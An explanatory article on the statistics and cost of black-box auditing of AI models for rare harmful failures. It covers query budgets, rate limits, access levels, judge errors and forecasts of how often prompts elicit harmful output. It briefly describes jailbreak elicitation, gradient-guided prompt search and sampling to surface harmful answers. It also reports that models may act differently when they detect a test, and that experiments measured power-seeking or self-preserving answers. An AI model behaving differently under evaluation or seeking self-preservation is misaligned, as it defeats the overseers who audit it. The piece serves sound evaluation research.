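# Query budgets and the limits of black-box auditing of AI models

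## What an auditor can ask of a model and what each answer reveals

An external audit of an AI model is done by people who do not work for the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing as methodical work in which a qualified outsider gathers evidence on whether a company's claims are true or its systems meet a standard. Non-profit groups such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute assess the most capable models. Often they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. They record as a failure any behaviour the audit sets out to catch, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon.

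Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of inputs, while deployed language models process billions a day. An audit of 1,000 inputs will most likely miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers, even though users will encounter that failure about 10,000 times in every billion answers.

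### Queries, judges and budgets

A query is one input together with the output the model returns for it. For a chatbot, this is a prompt and a reply. For an agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line, it is one complete run of the task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls such a run a "trial" and separates its transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) from its outcome (the state of the world afterwards). An agent may, for example, write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Runs of the same task also differ because models choose their words partly by chance.

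A program, another AI model or a person has to decide whether each output counts as a failure. Anthropic notes that programs are fast and cheap but misjudge valid answers in an unexpected form. AI judges can assess free text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. At two minutes per output, one person would need about 17 working years to judge a million outputs.

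Rare failures also make an AI judge's flags less reliable. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 outputs and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. In a million outputs, there will be about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, so a person still has to read the flagged outputs. The auditor also can't tell from the results whether the judge missed any of the real failures.

The query budget is the number of queries an auditor can make, and money is one limit on it. Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models in December 2026, costs 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. A token is a word or a piece of one. A short exchange with 500 tokens each way costs 2.4 cents, so a million of them cost 24,000 dollars. An agent run that reads a million fresh tokens and writes 50,000 costs 10 dollars,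 so the same money buys only 2,400 runs.

Companies also limit how fast and how much a customer can query a model. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists limits of 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2 and 500 dollars a month for the lowest standard tier. An auditor sending the short exchanges above at full speed would reach the monthly limit in under two hours, after about 20,800 queries. The highest standard tier allows 800,000 output tokens a minute and 200,000 dollars a month, enough for about 8.3 million queries in about three and a half days. Larger customers negotiate their own terms.

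Time also limits what an auditor can ask. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats 20 business days as the minimum for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Auditors can sometimes save money by accepting slower answers. Since November 2026, OpenAI has offered token rates 40% below standard to customers who accept an eight-hour window for the answer. This suits an auditor who sends all the questions at once, but it is poorly suited to a search in which each question depends on the last answer, since the auditor can complete only three rounds a day if every answer takes the full eight hours.

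Some of the budget also goes to waste. Brundage and colleagues list "crushingly low rate limits", model updates during an evaluation, and providers who silently swap in a weaker version under heavy load. An auditor who pools answers from before and after such a swap averages over two different models.

### From the final text to the weights

How much an auditor learns from a query depends on how much of the model's computation the auditor can see. A language model writes one token at a time. In one forward pass, the model's layers turn the input into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Software converts the scores to probabilities, samples one token from them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A backward pass runs the calculation in reverse to find how changing the input or the weights (the numbers learned in training) would change a chosen result.

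| What the auditor gets | What it contains | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | One token drawn at each position | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | The probability of each token, sometimes with a few alternatives | Grey-box |
| Activations | The numbers each layer computes during a forward pass | Grey-box if partial, white-box if complete |
| Gradients | The slopes from one backward pass | White-box |
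| Weights with fine-tuning | The model itself, to run, alter and train further | White-box |

These labels follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds a category, outside-the-box access, for information about how a company built and runs the system, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. This access doesn't require running the model, but it can help an auditor choose which inputs to try.

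A final output is a single draw from the model's distribution of possible answers. If the judge answers only yes or no, the auditor learns at most one bit from it. A hundred refusals in a row look the same whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in 100,000 or zero.

Output probabilities can separate those two cases. To learn how likely a model is to give one particular 20-token answer, the auditor appends the answer to the prompt, runs one forward pass and multiplies the probabilities of the 20 tokens. If the product is one in ten million, the auditor has measured in a single pass the probability of an answer that sampling would produce about once in ten million tries. Jones and colleagues use probabilities in this way for most of their experiments. They also caution that the probability of one exact wording may be a poor guide to how often the model gives useful instructions in any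 wording.

The calculation needs an interface that scores text the auditor supplies. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a narrower service, which returns the log probability of each token the model wrote, plus up to five of the most likely alternatives at each position. Some newer models lack even this. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that the company's reasoning models do not support the feature. On Google's forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no probabilities, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. Forum posts are weak evidence of company policy, but there is a plausible motive for withholding the probabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

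Activations come from the same forward pass as the output, so recording them takes no extra queries. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on activations to detect internal patterns associated with, for example, lying. A probe may detect something that never shows up in the text, but it also adds its own false alarms and misses.

To get a gradient, the auditor first picks one number to increase, such as the log-probability of a harmful reply. The backward pass then computes the slope of that number along every coordinate of the input, using roughly twice the compute of a forward pass. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, one backward pass gives the slopes for all 81,920 coordinates of a 20-token prompt. These slopes hold only for small changes, but a prompt can change only by whole tokens. The auditor can therefore use the gradient to choose candidate token swaps,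 but still has to test them with forward passes.

An auditor with access to the weights can query the model and also fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples. If a little fine-tuning brings out a dangerous skill, safety training probably hid the skill without removing it. An auditor who runs the model on separate hardware also avoids rate limits, so the budget depends on computing time instead. A company can allow nearly all of this without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which auditors can run any procedure they like on the model but cannot copy its weights.

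Other papers draw these lines differently, so the phrase "grey-box access" in an audit report doesn't by itself tell readers what access the auditor had. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Brundage and colleagues class custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access and the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as grey-box information. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, a grey-box investigator has server logs and system prompts but cannot see the model's internals.

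### Four tasks with different costs

Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars also deal with rare failures in systems too complex to analyse. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) divide this testing by goal, and most of their categories also apply to language models.

To **find one failure**, the auditor looks for any input x whose output breaks the rule. One confirmed case is enough, however the auditor found it. Because any search method is allowed, the case doesn't show how often the model fails. A red team (testers who play the attacker) that breaks a model on the third day has shown that the model can fail, but the failure may be common or very rare.

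**Estimating how often failures occur.** The auditor estimates the failure rate p, the probability that one query drawn from a stated distribution of inputs produces the failure. The same model has different failure rates on ordinary customer questions and on prompts from people trying to break it, so a failure rate means little without its distribution.

**Finding the worst input.** Corso and colleagues look for the most likely failure, meaning the input most probable in real use among all those that cause a failure. For a language model, the auditor may instead want the input that produces the bad behaviour most reliably, which is what a determined attacker wants. In either sense of "worst", the search has no natural stopping point, because a worse input may always lie just outside the region searched.

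**Showing that no failure exists** means proving a claim about every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different prompts of exactly 20 tokens, which is too many to test. Corso and colleagues note that more tests without a failure raise confidence in a system, but that a proof by sampling could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of them. Formal verification, which reasons mathematically about a system's internals, can prove the absence of failures in small neural networks, but they consider it generally out of reach for networks with millions or billions of weights. In practice, such a proof therefore requires white-box access, and for large models even that has not been sufficient.

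One audit can serve several of these goals. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) presents a method that estimates the failure probability and, in the process, finds individual failures and the most likely one. The method does not prove the absence of failures. Problems arise when readers mistake the result of one task for the result of another. For example, a clean run on 1,000 typical prompts is evidence about the failure rate, but readers may take it as evidence that no attack will work.

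### Two ways for a failure to be rare

A failure can be rare because very few inputs cause it, or because ordinary inputs each cause it in a tiny share of their possible outputs. The elicitation probability, from Jones and colleagues, distinguishes these cases. For a fixed input x, it is the probability that an output sampled for x shows the behaviour in question, as decided by the judge. The failure rate p is the average elicitation probability over the distribution of inputs.

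Two hypothetical pharmacy chatbots each receive the same 100,000 different questions, all equally often. A chatbot fails when it recommends a dangerous dose. The "concentrated" chatbot always fails on one question and never on the others. The "diffuse" chatbot has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing on any question. Both have an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, so each will produce about 100 dangerous replies in ten million conversations.

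An auditor who draws questions at random and asks each once cannot tell the chatbots apart by counting failures, but can do so with the same query budget by repeating questions. If the auditor picks one typical question and asks it 100,000 times, the diffuse chatbot will fail about once, while the concentrated one will almost certainly never fail, however many times it is asked. Once the auditor has found a failure, they can repeat the question that produced it. The concentrated chatbot will fail again immediately, while the diffuse one almost never will.

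The elicitation probability of the worst input is 1 for the concentrated chatbot and 1 in 100,000 for the diffuse one. An attacker who learns the concentrated chatbot's bad question can exploit it at will. Its maker can repair it by blocking that question, but blocking questions doesn't help with the diffuse chatbot.

More access also helps differently with the two kinds of failure. If the auditor can guess the wording of the dangerous reply, output probabilities will expose the diffuse failure from any single question. On the concentrated chatbot, the probability of that reply to an ordinary question may be zero or close to it, so the auditor still has to find the right question among 100,000. Gradients might help with the search if the reply becomes gradually more likely as the wording approaches the bad question, but they may not if its probability jumps from zero to one.

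Real models show both patterns. Jones and colleagues found many inputs with small but non-zero elicitation probabilities, often below 1 in 100, including attempted jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) that the model usually refuses. They also found that much of the risk in deployment frequently comes from the few inputs with the highest probabilities. Many interfaces let the user turn the sampling randomness down to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token. An auditor who does this to get repeatable results will miss almost all diffuse failures, but customers using the normal settings will still run into them.

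## How many random tests it takes to see a rare failure

Both pharmacy chatbots fail on one in 100,000 randomly drawn questions, so an auditor who asks each question once needs the same number of questions to find a failure in either. That number depends only on the failure rate p, as long as the test questions are drawn independently from the same distribution as real inputs.

### Seeing one failure

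If a model fails on a random query with probability p, then n independent queries all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This chance reaches 95% when (1 − p)^n falls to 0.05, which happens at n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1%, this approximation gives 300 queries, while the exact answer is 299.

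For the pharmacy chatbots, 3/p is 300,000 questions. An auditor who asks only 100,000 would see one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

The same calculation, run backwards, bounds the failure rate p after a clean run, one with no failures. If p were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of runs of n queries would be clean, so after a clean run the auditor can put p below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,000 queries, that bound is 0.3%. The bound rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. Statisticians call the 3/n bound the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), who credit the formula to Hanley, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

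The bound is a pessimistic limit and a poor estimate of the actual failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. Suppose an auditor runs ten test suites of 1,000 queries, each for a different kind of harm, and finds no failures. The limit for each suite is 0.3%, so adding the ten limits gives 3% for the sum of the failure rates. But if that sum were above 0.3%, all ten suites would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the correct limit on the sum is 0.3%.

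A clean run, meaning a test with no observed failures, is weaker evidence for a low harm rate over one twice as high when both rates are very small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares such pairs of rates for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is about 14 times as likely under the lower one, which is good evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If they are one in 100,000 and half that, the two probabilities differ by about a quarter of one percent, so a clean run is almost no evidence for the lower rate. At those rates, a single observed failure is still almost twice as likely under the higher one.

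Kaur also calculates that with at most 100,000 independent trials, a run with no failures cannot even double the odds in favour of the lower rate once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms that rare, Kaur wants developers to provide other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, though, and a low one for chatbots, since a short exchange with Claude Fable 5.2 costs 2.4 cents and 100,000 of them cost 2,400 dollars.

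### Measuring the rate

An auditor who sees k failures in n queries estimates the failure rate as k/n. If the true rate is p, the expected number of failures is np, and for rare events the actual number typically differs from it by about √(np). The relative error r is therefore about √(np)/(np), or 1/√(np), so reaching a given r takes about n = 1/(p r²) queries.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the auditor collects. A relative standard error of 10% takes 100 failures, and one of 1% takes 10,000. The estimate falls within one standard error of the true rate about 68% of the time. To be within 10% of the true rate 95% of the time, the auditor needs almost four times as many queries as for a 10% standard error.

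Many audits need to show that a model's failure rate is below some limit p₀. A run of 3/p₀ queries with no failures does this, but the test is strict. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit will produce at least one failure in such a run 78% of the time, and so be wrongly rejected.

Allowing some failures requires a larger sample. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems against a statistical model of their working conditions, bases the sample size on the width of the confidence interval around the estimate. By its formula, testing against a limit of one failure in a million takes about 7.7 million queries if the expected rate is half that. Even then, the estimate for a model with the expected rate will land on the wrong side of the cut-off about half the time, so the paper also has testers decide in advance how often they are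 willing to fail a good system. With 20 million queries, an auditor could pass any model that fails 12 times or fewer. A model exactly at the limit would then pass about 4% of the time, and one at half the limit about 79% of the time.

### One in a million

If a failure occurs once in a million queries, it takes 3 million queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 100 million to measure its rate with a standard error of 10% of that rate. The prices in the table are for exchanges of 500 tokens each way at Anthropic's rates for Fable 5.2, and they exclude the cost of judging the outputs.

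| Failure rate | Queries to see one failure (95%) | Price | Queries to know the rate within 10% | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $7 | 10,000 | $240 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $720 | 1 million | $24,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $72,000 | 100 million | $2.4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $72 million | 100 billion | $2.4 billion |

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists half-price tokens for customers who send requests in batches and wait for the answers. With that discount on Fable 5.2, the two one-in-a-million tasks would cost 36,000 dollars and 1.2 million dollars. A well-funded auditor could afford the first, which would take about 31 hours at the speed allowed on the highest standard tier. The second would take 43 days at that speed, and at full price the tier's monthly spending limit would extend it to a year.

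Testing agents is much more expensive. In an example from the same price list, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5, an older model, costs 70.5 cents. Three million such sessions would cost about 2.1 million dollars and take 125 days, even with a thousand running at once. 100 million sessions would cost about 70 million dollars.

Deployed systems answer this many queries very quickly. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, when the service had over 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI has since passed a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). A system that answers one billion queries a day answers 3 million in under four and a half minutes and 100 million in two hours and 24 minutes.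 At a failure rate of one in a million, it fails about 1,000 times a day.

So a system could pass an audit of 3 million queries without a failure and still fail up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to an average of one failure a day, the auditor would need 3 billion queries without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the same figure for showing that ordinary software fails at most once in a billion runs, and proposes a way to reduce the number of runs. The tester first uses symbolic reasoning to prove that most inputs cannot cause a failure, then samples only from the rest. If the rest make up a thousandth of real use, 3 million runs on them without a failure are enough. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for large language models.

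The paper's method also works when testers check the results as they go and stop once they look good enough. An ordinary confidence interval is then too optimistic, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky streak. Using intervals that stay valid at every check increases the number of runs needed by only a small factor.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A human or automated judge still has to find the three failures among 3 million outputs. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs, it will raise about 3,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in a thousand will be real. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem at Pinterest. When 0.1% of what users see breaks a rule and the AI labeller's false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about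 half of the flags are false.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator is a standard correction for judge errors. If the true failure rate is p, and the judge flags a share s of real failures and a share f of harmless outputs, then the overall flagged rate is s·p + f·(1 − p). Solving for p gives (flagged rate − f) / (s − f). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this formula to AI judges. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(s − f)², so a judge with s − f = 0.5 gives four times the variance of a perfect judge, which has s − f = 1.

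The correction is useless for a one-in-a-million failure. Even if the judge misses no failures, it flags 0.1001% of outputs, and real failures make up 0.0001 percentage points of that. To estimate the failure rate p within 10%, the auditor would have to know the false-positive rate f to one part in 10,000. By the relative-error formula, measuring f that precisely takes 100 billion outputs already known to be harmless.

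The practical alternative is to have a cheap model read every output and a person read only the ones it flags. Suppose the model is Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs 1 dollar per million input tokens and 5 dollars per million output tokens, and that it reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 for each output. Screening 3 million outputs then costs 6,000 dollars. If the model flags one output in 1,000 and a person spends two minutes on each, the reading takes about 100 hours. For 100 million outputs, the screening costs 200,000 dollars and the reading takes about 1.7 working years. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that labelling with an AI model, checked against expert judgments, cut costs more than tenfold compared with human review alone.

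A stronger AI judge could check the flags between the two stages. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, the person would have about 33 flags left to read, roughly an hour's work. That rate is probably too hopeful, because the harmless outputs that the first judge flags by mistake tend to be harder to classify than most. At Pinterest, experts who check the labeller's false positives typically find borderline material, which a second judge is likely to find difficult to classify as well.

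For agents, a program can sometimes do the first stage. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the boundaries of an assignment, first counts the violations that a program can verify, then uses an AI judge for other cases. Because this judge flags too many cases, the benchmark reports the verified violations separately as a lower bound.

Two-stage judging doesn't recover failures that the first judge misses, because nobody reads those outputs again. If the judge catches a share s of failures, the auditor needs 3/(s·p) queries for a 95% chance of flagging a real failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in customer-transaction agents. At that share, the 3 million queries become 15 million. The paper also notes that when such a judge flags nothing, this result puts no limit on the true failure rate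 unless humans have independently checked some outputs.

The rule of three also applies to checking the judge. If a person reads 3,000 unflagged outputs and finds no failure, the rate of missed failures could still be one in 1,000, a thousand times the rate the auditor is looking for. Testing the judge on known failures is more efficient. If it catches 300 out of 300, it probably misses fewer than 1% of failures like those. False alarms are just as hard to rule out. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a diagnostic test that gave no false positives in 13,000 cases and finds that its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 13,000. An AI judge with the same result could raise almost 700 false alarms in 3 million outputs.

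### The Verification Tax

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a set of limits on auditing calibration error in models that rarely make mistakes. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. For example, if a model is right on 97% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence, the gap for those answers is two percentage points.

The formulas use the number m of labelled answers (answers that someone has marked right or wrong), the model's error rate e, and a limit L on how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. In passive testing, the questions arrive at random and the auditor's estimate is off by an amount of order (L e / m)^(1/3). The auditor has to group answers of similar confidence. With B groups, averaging different gaps within a group produces an error of about L/B, and chance contributes about √(e B / m). Wider groups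 increase the first error, while narrower groups increase the second because each holds fewer answers. Choosing B to balance the two gives the cube root.

In active testing, the auditor chooses which confidence levels to test. The auditor uses half the labels to find where the model is overconfident or underconfident, and the rest to average within those regions. The error falls to order (e / m)^(1/2) and no longer depends on L. With 10,000 labels, an error rate of 5% and L = 1, the formulas give 1.7 percentage points for passive testing and 0.22 for active testing, leaving out constant factors. Halving the error takes eight times as many labels in passive testing and four times as many in active testing.

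The cube root mostly doesn't matter for harmful behaviour. A failure rate is a single average, so an auditor can estimate it by counting harmful outputs in a plain random sample, without forming groups. The standard error of that estimate, √(p/n), has the same form as the active rate. The cube root would matter if the auditor wanted to check a model's own risk scores against actual failure rates along the whole scale.

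Wang's threshold carries over much better. When the gap is as large as the error rate e, no test can detect it with far fewer than 1/e labels, so the boundary lies where the number of labels m times e is about 1. Well below that point, most samples contain no errors and cannot be distinguished from samples from a perfect model. The 3/p rule gives the same boundary at a stated confidence level. Wang's proof assumes that errors are about equally rare wherever the auditor looks, so it does not cover a search that finds inputs on which the model nearly always fails.

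The paper also separates detecting a gap from estimating its size. For an error rate of 1% and a gap of one percentage point, Wang lists 15 labels for detection and 10,000 for passive estimation. The 15 is a lower bound and too small to use as a sample size, since 15 answers from a model that errs 1% of the time contain no errors in 86% of cases. The growth rates are more informative. When the gap is as large as the error rate e, the labels needed grow as 1/e for detection and 1/e² for passive estimation. At one error in a million, that means on the order of a million labels for detection and a trillion for estimation. Measuring a failure rate of one in a million, rather than a gap, to within 10% of its value takes 100 million labels.

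Another of Wang's theorems shows that an auditor with the weights, the training data, the training logs and m fresh labelled answers still faces an error of at least order (e / m)^(1/2). This is because calibration depends on the world as well as the model. For example, the weights don't determine whether an answer about a drug dose is correct. White-box access helps only if it narrows the possible shapes of the calibration gap to a family with a few adjustable numbers.

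How far this extends to harmful behaviour depends on how failure is judged. The theorem's reasoning applies when the auditor needs outside labels, such as whether a recipe would really work or whether a human expert would call an answer dangerous. If a failure means that the output contains a particular string, the weights and the distribution of inputs fully determine the failure rate, so the auditor needs no outside labels and the remaining difficulty is computing the rate.

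Wang also shows that the amount of testing needed to check calibration grows exponentially with the number of steps in a chain of models, by about a thousandfold for ten steps with L = 2. An auditor who gives each complete agent run a single pass or fail still needs 3/p runs, however many steps each has. Wang's experiments used five question-answering benchmarks on which the models' error rates were about 4% or higher, so only the proofs support the results for error rates of one in a million.

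### Where the counts break down

Test sets seldom match real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that testers often have a stock of test cases with a different distribution. Suppose a model fails only in one language, which accounts for 1% of real conversations but 0.01% of the test set. A failure rate of one in a million in real use becomes one in 100 million in the test, and the number of queries needed rises from 3 million to 300 million. Jones and colleagues, who extrapolate from small samples to large deployments, assume that the two distributions are the same. They suggest that data from a beta test can bring them closer, although such data doesn't anticipate how use will change later. Even if the inputs match, the test won't reliably measure the failure rate in real use if the model detects the test and acts differently.

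The tests may also not be independent. An auditor might write 3,000 prompts and sample 1,000 answers to each, for 3 million queries. This is as good as testing 3 million different prompts when the failure is diffuse, like that of the second pharmacy chatbot, but only as good as testing 3,000 when it is concentrated. In the concentrated case, even if the auditor sees no failures, one input in 1,000 could still fail every time. Paraphrases of a few basic requests have the same weakness if the model responds to them in the same way.

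An auditor can also try to provoke the failure instead of sampling prompts at random. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The attack is nine times as likely to fail against a safe model as against an unsafe one, so a single failed attack is evidence that the model is safe. Getting equally strong evidence from random prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if the auditor were trying to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. But a failed attack gives no evidence if the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, so the auditor has to know its success rate on safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

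## Estimating rare failure rates from outputs with fewer queries

The 3/p rule counts each output only as a pass or a failure, so an almost harmful output adds no more to the estimate than a clearly harmless one. If the auditor can measure how close each output came to failure, a much smaller sample may be enough, but the auditor must then assume something about how near misses relate to failures that the sample does not contain.

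### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones and colleagues measure how close each prompt is to causing a failure by its elicitation probability, the probability that the prompt will produce one. Among 1,000 prompts that have produced no failure, some are still more likely than others to do so, and a larger set will usually contain prompts that are even more likely to. The method forecasts how high the highest elicitation probability will be as the number of prompts grows.

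A prompt with elicitation probability q has the score ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q and has no upper limit. Any forecast score converts back to a valid probability.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), shrinks exponentially as ψ rises. This means log S(ψ) = aψ + b, a straight line with a negative slope a. They fit the line by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. To forecast the worst score among n prompts, they find the score that one prompt in n exceeds by setting S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

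Their argument for the Gumbel pattern is an analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. The main support for the pattern is how well the line fitted in their experiments.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 prompts. The highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000, and the tenth highest is one in a million. About one prompt in 1,000 therefore has a probability of at least one in 10,000, and about one in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million. These two probabilities correspond to scores of −2.22 and −2.63. A line through these two points predicts that the highest score will rise by 0.41 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The real method fits the line to all ten of the highest values.

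| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

Running each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have shown no failure, yet the line predicts that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the harmful output about once in 60 tries. This estimate is sensitive to which prompts happen to be sampled. If the highest of the 1,000 probabilities had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the same calculation would have given about one in 3,000.

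### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They removed prompts that already contained the key word of the answer. For each remaining prompt, they computed the probability that each of four models would produce one specific harmful sentence. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They then drew evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts and used them to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts.

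The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Accuracy improved with larger evaluation sets, and with 900 prompts and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

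Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the baseline. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) attributes the method's tendency to overestimate to how it places the scores on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about one prompt in 1,000 would reach, but on a logarithmic scale the highest score is rarer than that on average. The scores therefore seem to rise faster with sample size than they do.

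Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n prompts once. This is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Their forecasts from 1,000 evaluation prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline. The aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability, as with the diffuse pharmacy chatbot.

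In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Their estimates of the highest probability were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. They caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what the model does in open-ended use.

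The forecasts were less useful for planning a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether a red team should have a cheap model write many attack prompts or a stronger model write fewer. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

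None of these tests covered a deployment more than 1,000 times larger than the evaluation set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold for billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to check. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that judging how well an extrapolation performs is extremely difficult in practice, and recommends relying mainly on theory.

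### When the interface hides the probabilities

Most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues depend on output probabilities. OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked them since the first one, o1-preview, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on the company's developer forum. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, obtained them from the newer models by switching reasoning off. An auditor who does this is testing the model in a mode that many customers don't use, and still can't get the probability of a harmful sentence that the model didn't write.

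The alternative is to sample many outputs for each prompt and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts, drawing 100 outputs per prompt, or 500 for topics on which fewer than ten prompts had produced a harmful answer. At that rate, an evaluation set of 1,000 prompts would take 100,000 to 500,000 queries instead of 1,000 forward passes. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, that many short exchanges would cost $2,400 to $12,000.

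The sampled forecasts were accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation set would remain the highest. But 100 outputs per prompt can't measure an elicitation probability far below one in 100. In the worked example above, the tenth-highest probability was one in a million, so an auditor would need millions of outputs per prompt and billions for the whole set. Sampling can therefore replace output probabilities only when at least ten prompts in the set produce failures often enough for the auditor to observe them. In that case, the auditor already knows that the model fails and uses the forecast to estimate how much worse the failures will get.

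*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that some prompts need many samples to reveal a harmful answer. The researchers sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models, sampling 10,000 answers per request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it answered more of them harmfully. The test took 3.13 million outputs per model, which would cost about $75,000 at Fable 5.2's prices. The paper's method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it alters the model's activations, which a black-box auditor can't do.

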